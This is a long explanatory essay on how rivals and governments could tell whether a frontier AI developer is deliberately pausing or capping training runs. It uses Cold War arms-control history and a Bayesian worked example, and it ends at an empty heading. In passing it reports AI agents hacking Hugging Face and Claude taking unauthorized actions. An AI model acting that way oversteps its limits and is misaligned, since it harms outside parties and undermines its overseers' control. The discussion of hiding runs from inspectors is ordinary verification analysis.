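# Detecting whether a frontier AI training run has been deliberately limited or halted

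## Frontier training runs and the ways a developer can hold back

A frontier training run is meant to produce an AI model at least as capable as the best that now exists. A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, carry out such runs in data centres full of specialised chips. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that they were holding back some of this training for safety reasons. Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a developer is doing so. If a developer does train less than it could, a rival may not notice, may notice but attribute it to a shortage of chips, or may believe the restraint is deliberate and slow down too. The outcome depends a good deal on what a training run consists of and how much of it outsiders can observe.

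"Frontier" has no settled meaning. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) sets out several definitions. Some compare a model with the best existing ones, others depend on whether it could seriously endanger the public, and governments tend to use a threshold of computation in their laws. The definition affects how outsiders can look for restraint. They can in principle check a threshold of computation without access to the model, but comparing it with the best models requires tests, and the standard rises whenever someone releases a better one.

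### How a frontier model is made

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, divide the development of a model into stages. Developers first collect and clean an immense quantity of text, images and other data. Pretraining follows, and is usually the largest single stage. The model, a network of adjustable numbers called weights, makes predictions about the data, and after each error an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve the next prediction. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The resulting base model has absorbed a great deal of information but still needs refining before it is a useful product.

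Much of the refining is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model improves by trial and error. The model attempts a task, such as a mathematics problem or a piece of programming, a program or a person scores the attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers alternate this training with evaluations, which test what the model can do and how it behaves, until the results satisfy them. Bengio and colleagues observe that recent gains have come increasingly from these later stages, and from letting models compute for longer when they answer, rather than from making models bigger. A developer that stopped pretraining could therefore keep improving its models for some time.

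Release is the last step, but a company can deploy a model to its own staff before any customer sees it. In September 2026, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) guessed that OpenAI's spending on AI per researcher jumped in late July because employees had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

Internal use matters because models now do part of the work of building their successors. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company was merging into its codebase in May 2026. Anthropic also tests each new model on the same task, which is to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Its best model achieved a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025 and about 52 times by April 2026, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Anthropic warns against reading these figures as speedups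 of real training runs, and people still chose most of the research problems. Because a finished frontier model helps build the next one, a developer can also hold back by limiting how it uses the model internally.

### FLOP, and why one set of chips does everything

Developers and regulators measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train the model. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. A chip's speed is measured separately, in FLOP per second. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, listed xAI's Grok 4 as the largest known run in mid-2026, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

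*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) uses a peak speed of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second for one of Nvidia's chips. At that speed, a hundred thousand chips would need about 58 days to reach Grok 4's total. Real runs fall well short of the peak. At a third of it, near the top of the range the paper assumes for pretraining, the same run would take almost six months. A developer can use fewer chips and train for longer, but Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense.

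Most of this arithmetic is multiplying large grids of numbers together, as *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) explains for the language models in its experiments. Inference, which means running a trained model, uses the same kind of arithmetic. To produce an answer, the chips pass text forwards through the network. In training, they also work out how each weight should change. RL involves both, since the model must generate many attempts at a task (inference) before the algorithm can update any weights. So when OpenAI tightened its security after its agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, it paused inference inside its research clusters, among other things, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

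A developer can therefore use one fleet of chips for research, training and serving customers, and shift the balance between them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 at the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, with the year's use divided about evenly between research and development and serving customers. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about a tenth of that on the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments, generating artificial training data, and unreleased models. The final runs' share was 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies.

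Combining the two estimates puts final runs at roughly a twentieth of OpenAI's spending on computing. This is crude, because the figures come from different years, and a run completed in three months would use far more than a twentieth of the fleet during that time. Still, such a small share would make a pause harder to see from outside, because most of what the chips do would continue.

### Six things that go by the name of restraint

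The companies' own word for holding back is "pacing", which Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) calls "anodyne". It is also vague. A developer that says it is pacing itself might be doing any of the following:

- capping a run's size: a company with enough chips for a run of 10²⁷ FLOP settles for 10²⁶;
- delaying its start: Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November 2026 to January 2027, as reported in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*;
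- pausing it midway: OpenAI stopped RL for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy;
- abandoning it: a company halts a run at the halfway mark and never goes back to it;
- withholding the finished model from release: Anthropic declined to release its model Mythos to the public in spring 2026, as described in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*;
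- barring the model from helping to build its successor: Anthropic has said that it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future ones.

A developer can hold back in training by capping, delaying, pausing or abandoning a run. In each case, less computation goes into the model or it goes in later, so in principle there is something physical to observe. Abandonment is probably the least visible afterward. Companies routinely train models they never release, so an abandoned run would leave no gap in the public record.

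Withholding a model does not limit training, because the developer has already spent the compute. Its staff may be using the model every day, and restricting that use takes a separate decision. According to Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*, Anthropic postponed the general release of some models in the autumn of 2026 and separately limited what its staff could do with another.

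A bar on using the model to build its successor does not directly reduce training either. The company could run its chips at full capacity for the whole 14 days. The bar slows the research that would make the next run better, and how much it slows depends on the length of the wait. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days almost worthless. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed 60 to 90 days as a starting point for a general rule. A much stricter version, from the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, appeared on Willison's weblog in June. It would forbid whichever company has the top-ranked model from using it for frontier AI work at all, while allowing everyone else to do so. Whatever its length, a bar of this sort is hard to detect from outside because it changes which tasks employees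 give to which model, but not necessarily the number of chips or the power they draw.

Actual cases tend to fit more than one of these categories. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned RL run on hold while smaller runs went ahead, which amounts to a delay for one run and a temporary cap on the others. Axios reported that Anthropic paused only its higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks. A cap means little unless its level and duration are specified. The first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, and Epoch extrapolated from the trend that there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027. A cap at that level would have constrained nobody in 2024 but would now constrain every leading developer. Hardware capacity is growing just as fast. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center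 can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a single Microsoft site in Atlanta could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 flagship model, 23 times a month.

### Noticing, attribution and continuing assurance

When a developer has chosen to train less, an outsider faces three separate tasks. Noticing means detecting that less training is taking place than expected. Attribution means judging that the reduction was the developer's choice and not the result of a shortage, a failure or concealment. Continuing assurance means having grounds to believe that the restraint still holds and that its end would be visible.

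An invented case shows that noticing a pause, attributing it to a deliberate choice, and detecting when it ends are separate problems. A company, Calder, starts a large pretraining run every spring. This year its managers decide to wait until their safety work has caught up. A competitor, Northgate, notices the change when a supplier mentions that the building Calder had prepared for the run is half idle. Northgate's analysts cannot agree on the reason: one thinks Calder's chips arrived late, another that an early attempt failed, and a third that the run has moved to an unknown site. Calder then lets in an auditor, who spends the last week of April reading internal records and settles the question of attribution by reporting that the chips were ready and the managers chose to wait. The auditor leaves on 1 May. Calder could begin the run the next day, and Northgate might not learn of it until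 the finished model came out months later.

The questions need not come up in that order. A company can announce a pause that no rival had noticed, and the announcement can come late. When Anthropic disclosed its RL pauses, most of that training had already resumed. Outsiders then hear an explanation before they have observed anything it would explain, and must decide whether to believe it.

In its June account, Anthropic makes a related distinction between "detectability", the lower standard, and verifiability. Anthropic argues that even detectability is much harder to achieve for AI than for earlier weapons technologies, because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and their inputs have many other uses. Detectability in this sense is close to noticing, and anything beyond that requires verification, meaning procedures that let one party check another's claims.

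### Who is watching whom

How much an outsider can learn about a training run depends on who is watching whom. Three cases matter most: a company watching a rival company, a government watching the companies on its own territory, and a state watching a rival state. A company has no right to enter its competitor's data centres and must rely largely on public information and whatever the competitor volunteers. A government can pass laws that compel its own companies to report and to admit inspectors. Rival states cannot compel each other, but both have intelligence services. Each may also suspect that the other's government and companies are working together to hide a run.

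In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing the growth of AI capabilities. He proposed roughly the following three steps, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The evaluators could in principle serve any of the three kinds of observer, if the observer trusts them.

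Rivals care about all this because a developer that holds back alone may lose its lead, and leads are short. Amodei says that only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and that their lead over the major Chinese developers seldom exceeds six to 12 months. A six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. Anthropic's delay may have set it back less than that, since it kept smaller research projects going, but outsiders can't easily tell how much less.

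In an essay on what he calls capability restraint, Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, says that a developer that is ahead can "burn" its lead, slowing down for as long as the lead lasts without falling behind. A developer with no lead can only drop out of the race, and those that remain still pose the same risks. Carlsmith argues that if the danger is great enough, a developer may still prefer to go slowly unless its rivals hurry. Its decision then depends on what it believes its rivals are doing.

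## Schelling on restraint that an adversary can see

The economist Thomas Schelling studied a similar problem between the United States and the Soviet Union. Each government might have been willing to build fewer or less dangerous weapons if the other did the same, but neither trusted the other's word. Schelling argued that they could still reach understandings, because each was constantly inferring the other's intentions from what it built, where it deployed its weapons and what it left unused. He called this tacit bargaining. A developer that trains less in the hope that its rivals will follow is bargaining in much the same way.

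Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) deals with limited war, in which enemies fight but hold back some weapons or spare some territory. His essay "Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization," published the same year, extends the idea to weapons in peacetime. "Signals and Feedback in the Arms Dialogue" appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in January 1965, and *Arms and Influence* (1966) covers both limited war and peacetime arms. Schelling notes in its preface that some chapters rework articles from the *Bulletin*.

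By 1960 Schelling thought that the American and Soviet governments already had a few unwritten understandings about restraint. Both kept their patrolling bombers behind certain lines, and neither jammed the other's military communications. Each side observed these limits because it expected the other to drop them otherwise. This did not require goodwill, and Schelling suspected that the two sides would understand each other better if they openly admitted their distrust.

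Schelling's argument depends on four premises, though he never listed them. Restraint influences a rival only if the rival perceives it, reads it as intended, and can tell what response the other side wants. Finally, limits hold best when they are simple, conspicuous and different in kind from the alternatives. The first two premises restate the problems of noticing and attribution.

### What the rival has to perceive

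In the late 1950s many Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States. This belief in a "missile gap" spurred the American government to develop and buy more weapons, and it largely kept to those decisions after discovering the mistake. The Soviet government, which had encouraged the mistake or at least let it stand, got no credit for building fewer missiles than Americans expected. Schelling concluded in *Arms and Influence* that governments arm in response to what they believe about each other, often on incomplete evidence.

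*Reciprocal Measures* gives an example in which either side feels safe as long as its enemy has less than twice as many missiles. The following missile counts are invented to illustrate Schelling's ratio. A government that has 100 missiles and can count 120 on the other side has no need to build more. If it knows only that the other side has between 100 and 400, it needs more than 200 to feel safe, and its own expansion may then alarm the enemy.

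A government that is holding back may want its enemy to know it. Schelling pointed out that this is awkward, because Soviet leaders would have had to give the Americans convincing evidence of how few missiles they had without revealing where the missiles were. An AI developer has a similar problem if the best evidence that it is training less would also expose its research.

A rival may also see a change and misread its purpose. Schelling imagined an American government that relies more on missile-carrying submarines. Submarines are hard to destroy in a surprise attack, so their crews have less need to fire in a hurry, and the shift could make both countries safer. The government might be willing to pay for it only if the Soviet Union made a similar change, but Soviet leaders could easily see it as just one more set of new weapons. A treaty can specify what each government must do even if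 their motives stay obscure. Without a treaty, the rival has to understand the purpose of the action, which is why the political scientist Robert Jervis and others later focused so much on what makes a signal believable.

Schelling advised explaining the policy seriously to an audience at home, acting consistently with the explanation, and letting the adversary overhear. He had some evidence that Soviet officials both listened and knew that others were listening to them. In *Arms and Influence*, he recounts that after Western experts closely studied a Soviet book on military strategy, its authors toned down some of their more extreme claims in the second edition. They could have had other reasons, so the evidence is only suggestive.

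Schelling's clearest example of a country telling a rival what response it wants dates from 1912. Winston Churchill, then in charge of the British navy, learned that Germany planned to buy about a quarter more battleships than he had expected. The cabinet sent a minister to Berlin with an offer. If Germany kept to its original plan, Britain would keep to its own; otherwise Britain would build two ships for every extra German one. The Germans could tell what counted as restraint, what they would get for it and what would happen if they refused. Germany enlarged its fleet anyway. Schelling concludes only that Britain lost nothing by trying, because it had not delayed its own shipbuilding while it waited for an answer.

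Schelling judged that President Eisenhower held defence spending down mainly for economic reasons and partly to avoid aggravating the arms race. A Soviet analyst would have had trouble separating the two motives. Eisenhower's budgets also made no offer of reciprocal restraint and gave the Soviet Union no figure to match.

### "No gas" and "some gas"

Germany and its Western enemies never used poison gas against each other in battle during the Second World War. They had signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed it, but Schelling did not think the protocol explained much of their restraint, because the only way to enforce it was to threaten to use gas in return. He thought the simplicity of a rule against any use of gas mattered more.

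A rule of "no gas" is unambiguous, whereas a rule allowing some gas has to specify how much, where and in what circumstances. Armies might have used gas only against soldiers, only in defence or only after a warning, and Schelling allowed that some of these rules might have made sense or treated the two sides more equally. But enemies who cannot negotiate have to guess which rule the other has in mind, and total abstention is almost the only one that both are likely to think of. If they guess differently the first time, they may lose the chance of any limit.

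In the fourth chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling makes the same argument about nuclear weapons. A government that proposes to use ten has to explain why it would not use eleven. A small nuclear bomb may do no more damage than a large enough load of ordinary explosives, but everyone regards the two as different, so everyone can recognise when a government crosses from one to the other. Geography can also provide recognisable limits. In the Korean War, the United States did not bomb across the Yalu River into China, and its enemies did not attack American bases in Japan. Even an arbitrary line of latitude can work because it is on everybody's map.

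Schelling accepted that the simplest limit may favour one side or be a nuisance to both. If each side holds out for a limit that suits it better, they may never settle on the same one.

Schelling's examples may have other explanations. A reader commenting on extracts from his book on the blog Isegoria argued that gas shells were useful only in narrow circumstances and took up transport that armies preferred to use for high explosive. If so, part of what looks like mutual restraint was indifference, and neither side could have counted on it once gas became worth using. An outsider who sees a company forgo some kind of training has the same reason to doubt that the company is giving up anything it values.

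### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958 to 1961

By early November 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had all stopped testing nuclear weapons. They had just opened talks in Geneva on a permanent ban, but no treaty bound any of them yet. In 1960, while the moratorium was still in force, Schelling called it a genuine case of arms control. Each side was giving up improvements to its weapons, each could see that the other was doing the same, and each would probably resume if the other did. He doubted that public opinion alone could explain the moratorium.

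The moratorium fit Schelling's premises unusually well. The three governments had announced it, the appropriate response was obvious, and because all three had been testing until that autumn, nobody could attribute the pause to an inability to test. The rule also covered all tests, which Schelling thought made it much more durable than a selective one. If each side had chosen which bomb sizes, altitudes and locations to give up, they would probably have chosen differently, and each would then have had to judge whether the other had given up as much.

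A large nuclear explosion in the atmosphere is easy to detect because it scatters radioactive debris that aircraft can collect far away, and distant instruments can record its pressure wave. An underground explosion is harder to identify because on a seismograph it can resemble a small earthquake. In the summer of 1958, Western and Soviet scientists designed a network of monitoring posts to police a test ban, but nobody ever built the network. American researchers then worked out that a tester could muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity, a technique known as decoupling. Schelling expected new ways of evading any limit to emerge like this. Even if somebody solved the problem of decoupling, another overlooked method might turn up a year later.

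Schelling wrote that without a right to inspect, the Americans could not be sure the Soviet Union had kept to the moratorium on nuclear tests, though it probably had, except perhaps for the tests that were easiest to disguise. It was also not entirely clear what counted as a test. During the moratorium, American scientists at Los Alamos ran experiments that released minute amounts of nuclear energy, and their government did not count these as tests.

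The arrangement weakened in stages. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower announced that the United States considered itself free to resume testing but would give notice first. France, which had never joined, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb on 1 September. The United States resumed testing underground two weeks later. In March 1962 President Kennedy complained of secret preparations and said that the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspection.

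So restraint without a treaty lasted almost three years. The other governments learned immediately when it ended, but they had little warning, because they could detect explosions much better than preparations. The treaty that followed in 1963 set the limit where cheating was easiest to catch. It drew another distinction in kind, banning tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space but not underground.

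Outsiders can detect a large nuclear test within hours or days, but a moratorium on training could break down months before they knew, as in the invented case of Calder.

### Four limits on AI training

A rule against any new frontier training run is the nearest AI equivalent of "no gas". It contains no number, and a rival would know at once how to reciprocate. But if developers may keep improving existing models with RL, someone has to decide how much extra training makes a new model, which is a "some gas" question. A ban on pretraining new base models would be clearer, although it would still allow a good deal of progress. Either version would favor a company that had just finished a run over one about to start. Schelling thought rivals might have to accept this kind of unfairness.

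This limit has the clearest boundary of the four, but outsiders cannot easily see anyone cross it. Unlike an army that crosses a river in the open, a company starts a forbidden run inside a building where the same chips were already running other work.

A cap measured in FLOP is a matter of degree, so a developer allowed to use 10²⁶ may ask why 1.2 × 10²⁶ is not acceptable. A figure that everyone already knew would give the cap some of the force of a line of latitude, and California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, already uses 10²⁶. But nobody outside the company can read off how many operations a run has used, the way an officer can find a line of latitude on a map. At a third of their peak speed, the hundred thousand chips in the earlier calculation for Grok 4 would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 35 days, and the run would look the same from outside the next day.

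A six-week delay is also a matter of degree. Anthropic's delay had a definite length, but outsiders can see a delay only if they know when the run would otherwise have started, so a company that keeps its schedule secret has to tell them it is late. A fixed delay also expires whether or not anyone matches it. Schelling had in mind one side abstaining for as long as the other does, which gives the other a reason to join in. Under a fixed delay, a rival that continues gains up to six weeks, and one that stops gets nothing extra for it. A developer could do better by naming a date before which it will not begin pretraining and offering to extend it if others adopt the same date. Competitors could easily understand and match such a date, though it would be no easier to check than a delay.

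A slower pace has no clear boundary. Suppose a developer increased its training compute fourfold a year instead of following the industry's fivefold trend. Its largest run would be only 20% smaller than it would otherwise have been after one year, and about half the size after three. To notice the difference in the first year, an outsider would need to know, to within a few per cent, both the size of the run and the size the developer could have managed. The slowdown would resemble Eisenhower's budgets, which were low for several reasons and gave the other side nothing definite to copy.

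When there is no natural landmark to coordinate on, one side can sometimes supply one. Schelling imagined two parachutists, one of whom happens to remark that if he ever had to meet somebody on the ground, he would head for the highest hill. If they then jump and get separated, both will head for the hill, even if the other man thought it a stupid idea, because it is the only suggestion either has heard. A developer that published a definite limit might likewise give its competitors a point to converge on, provided that nobody published a different one. On the related question of how long a company should wait before using a new model to build its successor, Anthropic, Amodei and Howard have already proposed three different rules. Howard's, which bars the leading company outright, is by far the strictest, but it is the only one that does not depend on choosing a number.

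### Wohlstetter's objection

A rival may fully understand a limit and still decline to match it. The American strategist Albert Wohlstetter thought something like this had happened in the 1960s. He disputed the "action-reaction" theory of the arms race, which held that each superpower habitually overestimated the other, built too much in response, and so frightened the other into building more. That theory implies that restraint by one side should calm the other.

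Wohlstetter (1974), in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?*, tested the claim that the United States habitually overestimated Soviet forces. He compared 51 long-range forecasts of Soviet missile and bomber numbers, which American defence secretaries had presented between 1962 and 1972, with what the Soviet Union went on to deploy. One forecast from February 1962, for example, predicted that the Soviet Union would have between 350 and 650 intercontinental missile launchers in mid-1967. In his second article, Wohlstetter concluded that after the brief episode of the missile gap, the Americans had regularly underestimated Soviet deployments. Meanwhile, American spending on strategic forces had fallen steeply from its level of 1956 to 1961. The Arms Control Association's *The Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate in Foreign Policy* quotes his conclusion that there can be no race "between parties moving in quite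 different directions".

He also attacked the theory's logic. A large threat can discourage a response by making it look futile. Robert McNamara, defence secretary for most of the 1960s, had used this argument against building a thick missile defence. Conversely, a government that expects its adversary to do nothing may be tempted to act. Making unilateral restraint more conspicuous could therefore also make it easier to exploit.

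The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), an American think tank that favours strong nuclear forces, cites cases in which the Soviet Union acted after the United States had not, and others in which it did nothing in response to an American move. Trachtenberg concludes that the record fits neither the theory that arming provokes arming nor the theory that restraint produces restraint. Wohlstetter did not say that the United States was spending too little, according to a letter in *Readers Continue the 1974 Wohlstetter-Warnke Debate* (2019) objecting to how the Arms Control Association had presented his views.

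His best-known opponent was Paul Warnke, who later ran the American arms control agency and negotiated with the Soviet Union over strategic weapons. In a passage that Arms Control Wonk (2014) reproduces, Warnke warned that if the United States bought unneeded weapons to bargain from strength, the Soviet Union would respond with comparable ones. Wohlstetter's figures show that the Soviet Union armed while American spending fell, but they don't show how much it would have armed if American spending had risen, so they don't refute Warnke's warning.

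Whether an adversary sees restraint also depends on what it measures. American budgets fell, but in 1970 the United States began fitting its missiles with several warheads that could each strike a different target. A Soviet planner who counted warheads would have seen no restraint. The same ambiguity could arise in AI if a company used less compute but learned to use it more efficiently.

Another possible reply is that reactions take years. In *Arms and Influence* Schelling expected them to be slow, uneven and sometimes irrational. He also thought that either superpower could speed up the other's arms production within a year or two but was unlikely to slow it down nearly so fast. The Soviet build-up of the late 1960s could thus have been a delayed response to the American build-up at the start of the decade. But if the delay is flexible enough, the theory fits almost any sequence of events.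 Wohlstetter similarly complained that the theory is merely a "portentous tautology" if "reaction" also covers cutting forces or leaving them unchanged.

The strongest defence of Schelling is probably that falling American budgets were never the kind of restraint he described. Nobody had told the Soviet government that the budgets depended on its behaviour, and it had no obvious way to reciprocate. Schelling also thought that bargaining over arms involves threats as well as offers. He wrote that the negotiations over nuclear tests contained both "We won't if you don't" and "And we will if you do." The moratorium is therefore a fairer test of his view than the budgets, and its result is mixed, since it held for almost three years before the Soviet Union ended it.

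Wohlstetter's warning still applies to a developer that slows down unconditionally, because a competitor could notice the delay, accept that it was deliberate, and use the time to catch up. To deter that, a developer would have to make its restraint conditional and be able to tell whether the competitor was holding back too. Researchers could use formal models of reciprocity to work out how reliably the developer would need to know this.

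## Telling restraint from shortage, failure and secrecy

Deliberate restraint is only one possible reason for a developer not to produce the large model that outsiders expected. In the invented case of Calder, Northgate's analysts suggested late chips, a failed attempt and a secret site. They could also have suggested that Calder had moved its chips from pretraining to other work, had found a more efficient way to train, or thought it was a bad time to launch a product. An outsider has to weigh these explanations against one another, and several can be true at once.

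### Six other reasons for a missing run

A shortage of chips or electricity is the most ordinary explanation. Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. To tell a shortage from restraint, an outsider needs evidence of spare capacity: when the chips arrived, when the site got its power, and whether the company was rationing its paying customers then. A company that is short of chips will probably start its run soon after it gets more, whereas one that is holding back won't start even though it has the chips.

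Some companies may be in both positions, and may present a pause forced by a shortage as restraint. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, describes a similar difficulty with states that are growing stronger. Such a state may cooperate now because others constrain it, so its cooperation is poor evidence of what it will do once the constraints weaken. A pause by a company waiting for chips is likewise poor evidence of what it will do once they arrive.

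A failed run can usually be told apart from one that never started, because the chips draw power for weeks or months and then no model appears. But a run that managers stop midway for safety reasons leaves the same evidence as a failed one. Internal records could show which happened, particularly the measurements of how well the model was learning and whatever the managers wrote when they stopped. Without those records, an outsider has to rely on the company's account, and a company has a strong incentive to describe an embarrassing failure as caution.

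If a developer has shifted its computing from pretraining to RL or inference, its chips stay busy. Outsiders may see several new versions of the same base model in quick succession, or a jump in the number of customers. The pace of improvement is probably the best test of whether the shift was restraint. A company that moved its chips because RL was producing larger gains should improve its models at least as fast as before, while one that was holding back should improve them more slowly. The test can mislead, because a company that gives up pretraining for safety reasons may still make good progress through RL.

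Better algorithms also leave the pace of improvement unchanged, and price is a further clue. When a new model matches a bigger predecessor and is much faster and cheaper to use, its developers have probably found better algorithms.

Commercial timing is harder to rule out, since companies rarely publish their launch plans. Useful evidence includes whether the company has delayed training or only the release of a finished model, and whether it said beforehand what would end the delay. A competitor's launch of a better model is also a useful test, because a company that was only waiting for a good moment will tend to respond, while one holding back for safety reasons should continue to do so even as it loses customers.

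Concealment differs from the other five because a company with a secret run arranges the evidence to make outsiders believe in restraint or, failing that, a shortage. Observers can look for chip purchases that exceed what the known sites hold, or for staff who suddenly get more done with no public model to explain it. Willison's guess about OpenAI's researchers rested on the second kind of clue.

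### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly a hundred times as much training compute as the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pretraining to continue that pattern. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimated that GPT-5 had probably used less than its immediate predecessor, GPT-4.5. The exact amounts are uncertain.

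Epoch AI's explanation combines several of the causes above, including better methods. Until about September 2024, most developers used around a hundred times as much compute on pretraining as on everything that followed. New techniques for training models to reason then let developers cut pretraining roughly tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that cost $20 million to pretrain could match one that cost $200 million, with $2 million spent on refining each.

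That doesn't explain why OpenAI did not apply the new techniques to a model as big as GPT-4.5 to get an even better model. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, training data and spare computing power for the necessary experiments. OpenAI was also under commercial pressure, because Anthropic's models had been beating its own at programming and people had been expecting GPT-5 since late 2023. Failure played a part too. Epoch AI suspects that GPT-4.5 began as an attempt at GPT-5, and its analyst Josh You told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

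This explanation does not involve restraint. Including experiments, the compute OpenAI used to develop GPT-5 was probably greater than for GPT-4.5, since its yearly spending on computing for research and development was nearly doubling, to about $9 billion in 2025. A rival would have seen a decline if it estimated only the final run, but rapid growth if it estimated the whole budget. If OpenAI had announced in August 2025 that it was training less out of caution, the estimate for the final run would have seemed to confirm the claim.

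GPT-5 was not unusual. Epoch AI found that most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. The compute used in the largest runs grew fivefold a year, or more than 50-fold over that period, but those runs did not always produce the best models. Anyone who expected the leading models to follow the trend for the largest runs would have seen a long slowdown, which could have happened without any developer holding back.

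### Flyorov's letter to Stalin

Restraint and secrecy can look alike from outside, and a rival that mistakes one for the other may speed up. The observer in the best-known case, from the Second World War, correctly suspected secrecy.

In early 1942 Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist who had helped discover that uranium atoms can split on their own, noticed that recent physics journals from the United States, Britain and Germany did not mention nuclear fission. He concluded that scientists there were working on it in secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet effort. Pais (1990), in *Stalin, Fuchs and the Soviet Bombs*, reports that earlier letters to the official responsible for science had gone unanswered. The effect of the letter to Stalin is unclear, but Igor Golovin, who worked on the Soviet bomb in the 1940s, thought it might have played some role.

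Flyorov's inference was well grounded because silence was so unusual. Physicists in several countries had been pursuing the same research and publishing their results. As late as 1940 Rudolf Peierls, a German refugee working in Birmingham, published a paper on how to calculate the amount of uranium needed for a chain reaction. Both the British and Soviet estimates for a bomb drew on it. Loss of interest is unlikely to explain why a whole field that had published this freely would go quiet in three countries.

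Even so, the silence did not show how much each country was doing. The historian David Holloway says in the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway’s Interview* that Britain decided in the late summer of 1941 to make a bomb, while Germany essentially decided not to. He has seen an estimate that the whole German project involved about 1,000 people. Flyorov was right that German scientists were still working on fission, but a reader of the journals could not have distinguished their modest programme from the American one.

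The same reasoning would have misled someone in the West who applied it to the Soviet Union. In 1941 two Soviet physicists calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium, but they never published the result because Germany invaded. According to the *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*, many researchers joined the army, the leading institutes moved east, and work on using fission stopped until intelligence arrived about the programmes abroad. An American who noticed the missing papers and reasoned as Flyorov did would have concluded that the Soviets had a secret bomb project, when in fact they were short of physicists.

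This method works less well on AI companies than it did on physicists in 1942, because the companies already publish little about how they train their best models. It is normal for a company to say nothing about its next run, whatever it is doing.

### A worked example with Bayes' rule

An observer can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a piece of evidence should change their confidence in an explanation. The observer starts with a probability for the explanation (the prior), estimates how likely the evidence would be if the explanation were true and if it were false, and combines the three numbers into a new probability (the posterior). The figures below are illustrative.

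Suppose Northgate thinks there is a 0.2 chance that Calder is deliberately holding back. Nine months then pass without a new large model. Under restraint the probability of such a gap is 0.9, since Calder might still release something it had already trained. Under all the other explanations together, including business as usual, it is 0.5. The two possibilities then carry these weights:

- restraint and a gap: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18
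- no restraint and a gap: 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40

The posterior is 0.18 divided by the total of 0.58, or about 0.31. Nine months of waiting have raised Northgate's estimate by only 11 percentage points, because gaps like this are common without restraint too. Even if restraint always produced such a gap, the posterior would be one in three.

Now suppose an inspector visits Calder and reports that the chips were working, the company had planned a run, its managers chose to wait, and no large run was going on. The probability of such a report is 0.95 if Calder is holding back and 0.1 if it is not. The weights are then 0.31 × 0.95, or about 0.295, for holding back and 0.69 × 0.1, or about 0.069, against. Dividing the first by their sum raises the probability that Calder is holding back from 0.31 to about 0.81.

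A clean inspection report raises the estimate much more than the gap does because it is 9.5 times as likely under restraint as otherwise, while the gap is only 1.8 times as likely. The first ratio is high because a company that isn't holding back would rarely pass, but that depends on how the inspector works. If Calder could choose which buildings and records to show, it might pass 60% of the time without any restraint. The same clean report would then raise the estimate from 0.31 to only 0.42.

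The conclusion also depends on the prior. An observer who started with a 0.05 probability of restraint and saw the same evidence, including the more reliable inspection, would finish at about 0.47. Two rivals can therefore reason correctly from the same evidence about a company and still disagree about whether it has stopped. If Robert Jervis is right that decision-makers tend to see what they expect to see, a suspicious rival may also give the inspection less weight than it deserves.

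The example also groups explanations that call for different responses. Northgate has nothing urgent to fear from Calder if Calder is short of chips, but may already be behind if Calder is hiding a run. An observer who cares about the difference would need a separate probability for each explanation.

### Signals, indices and costly signals

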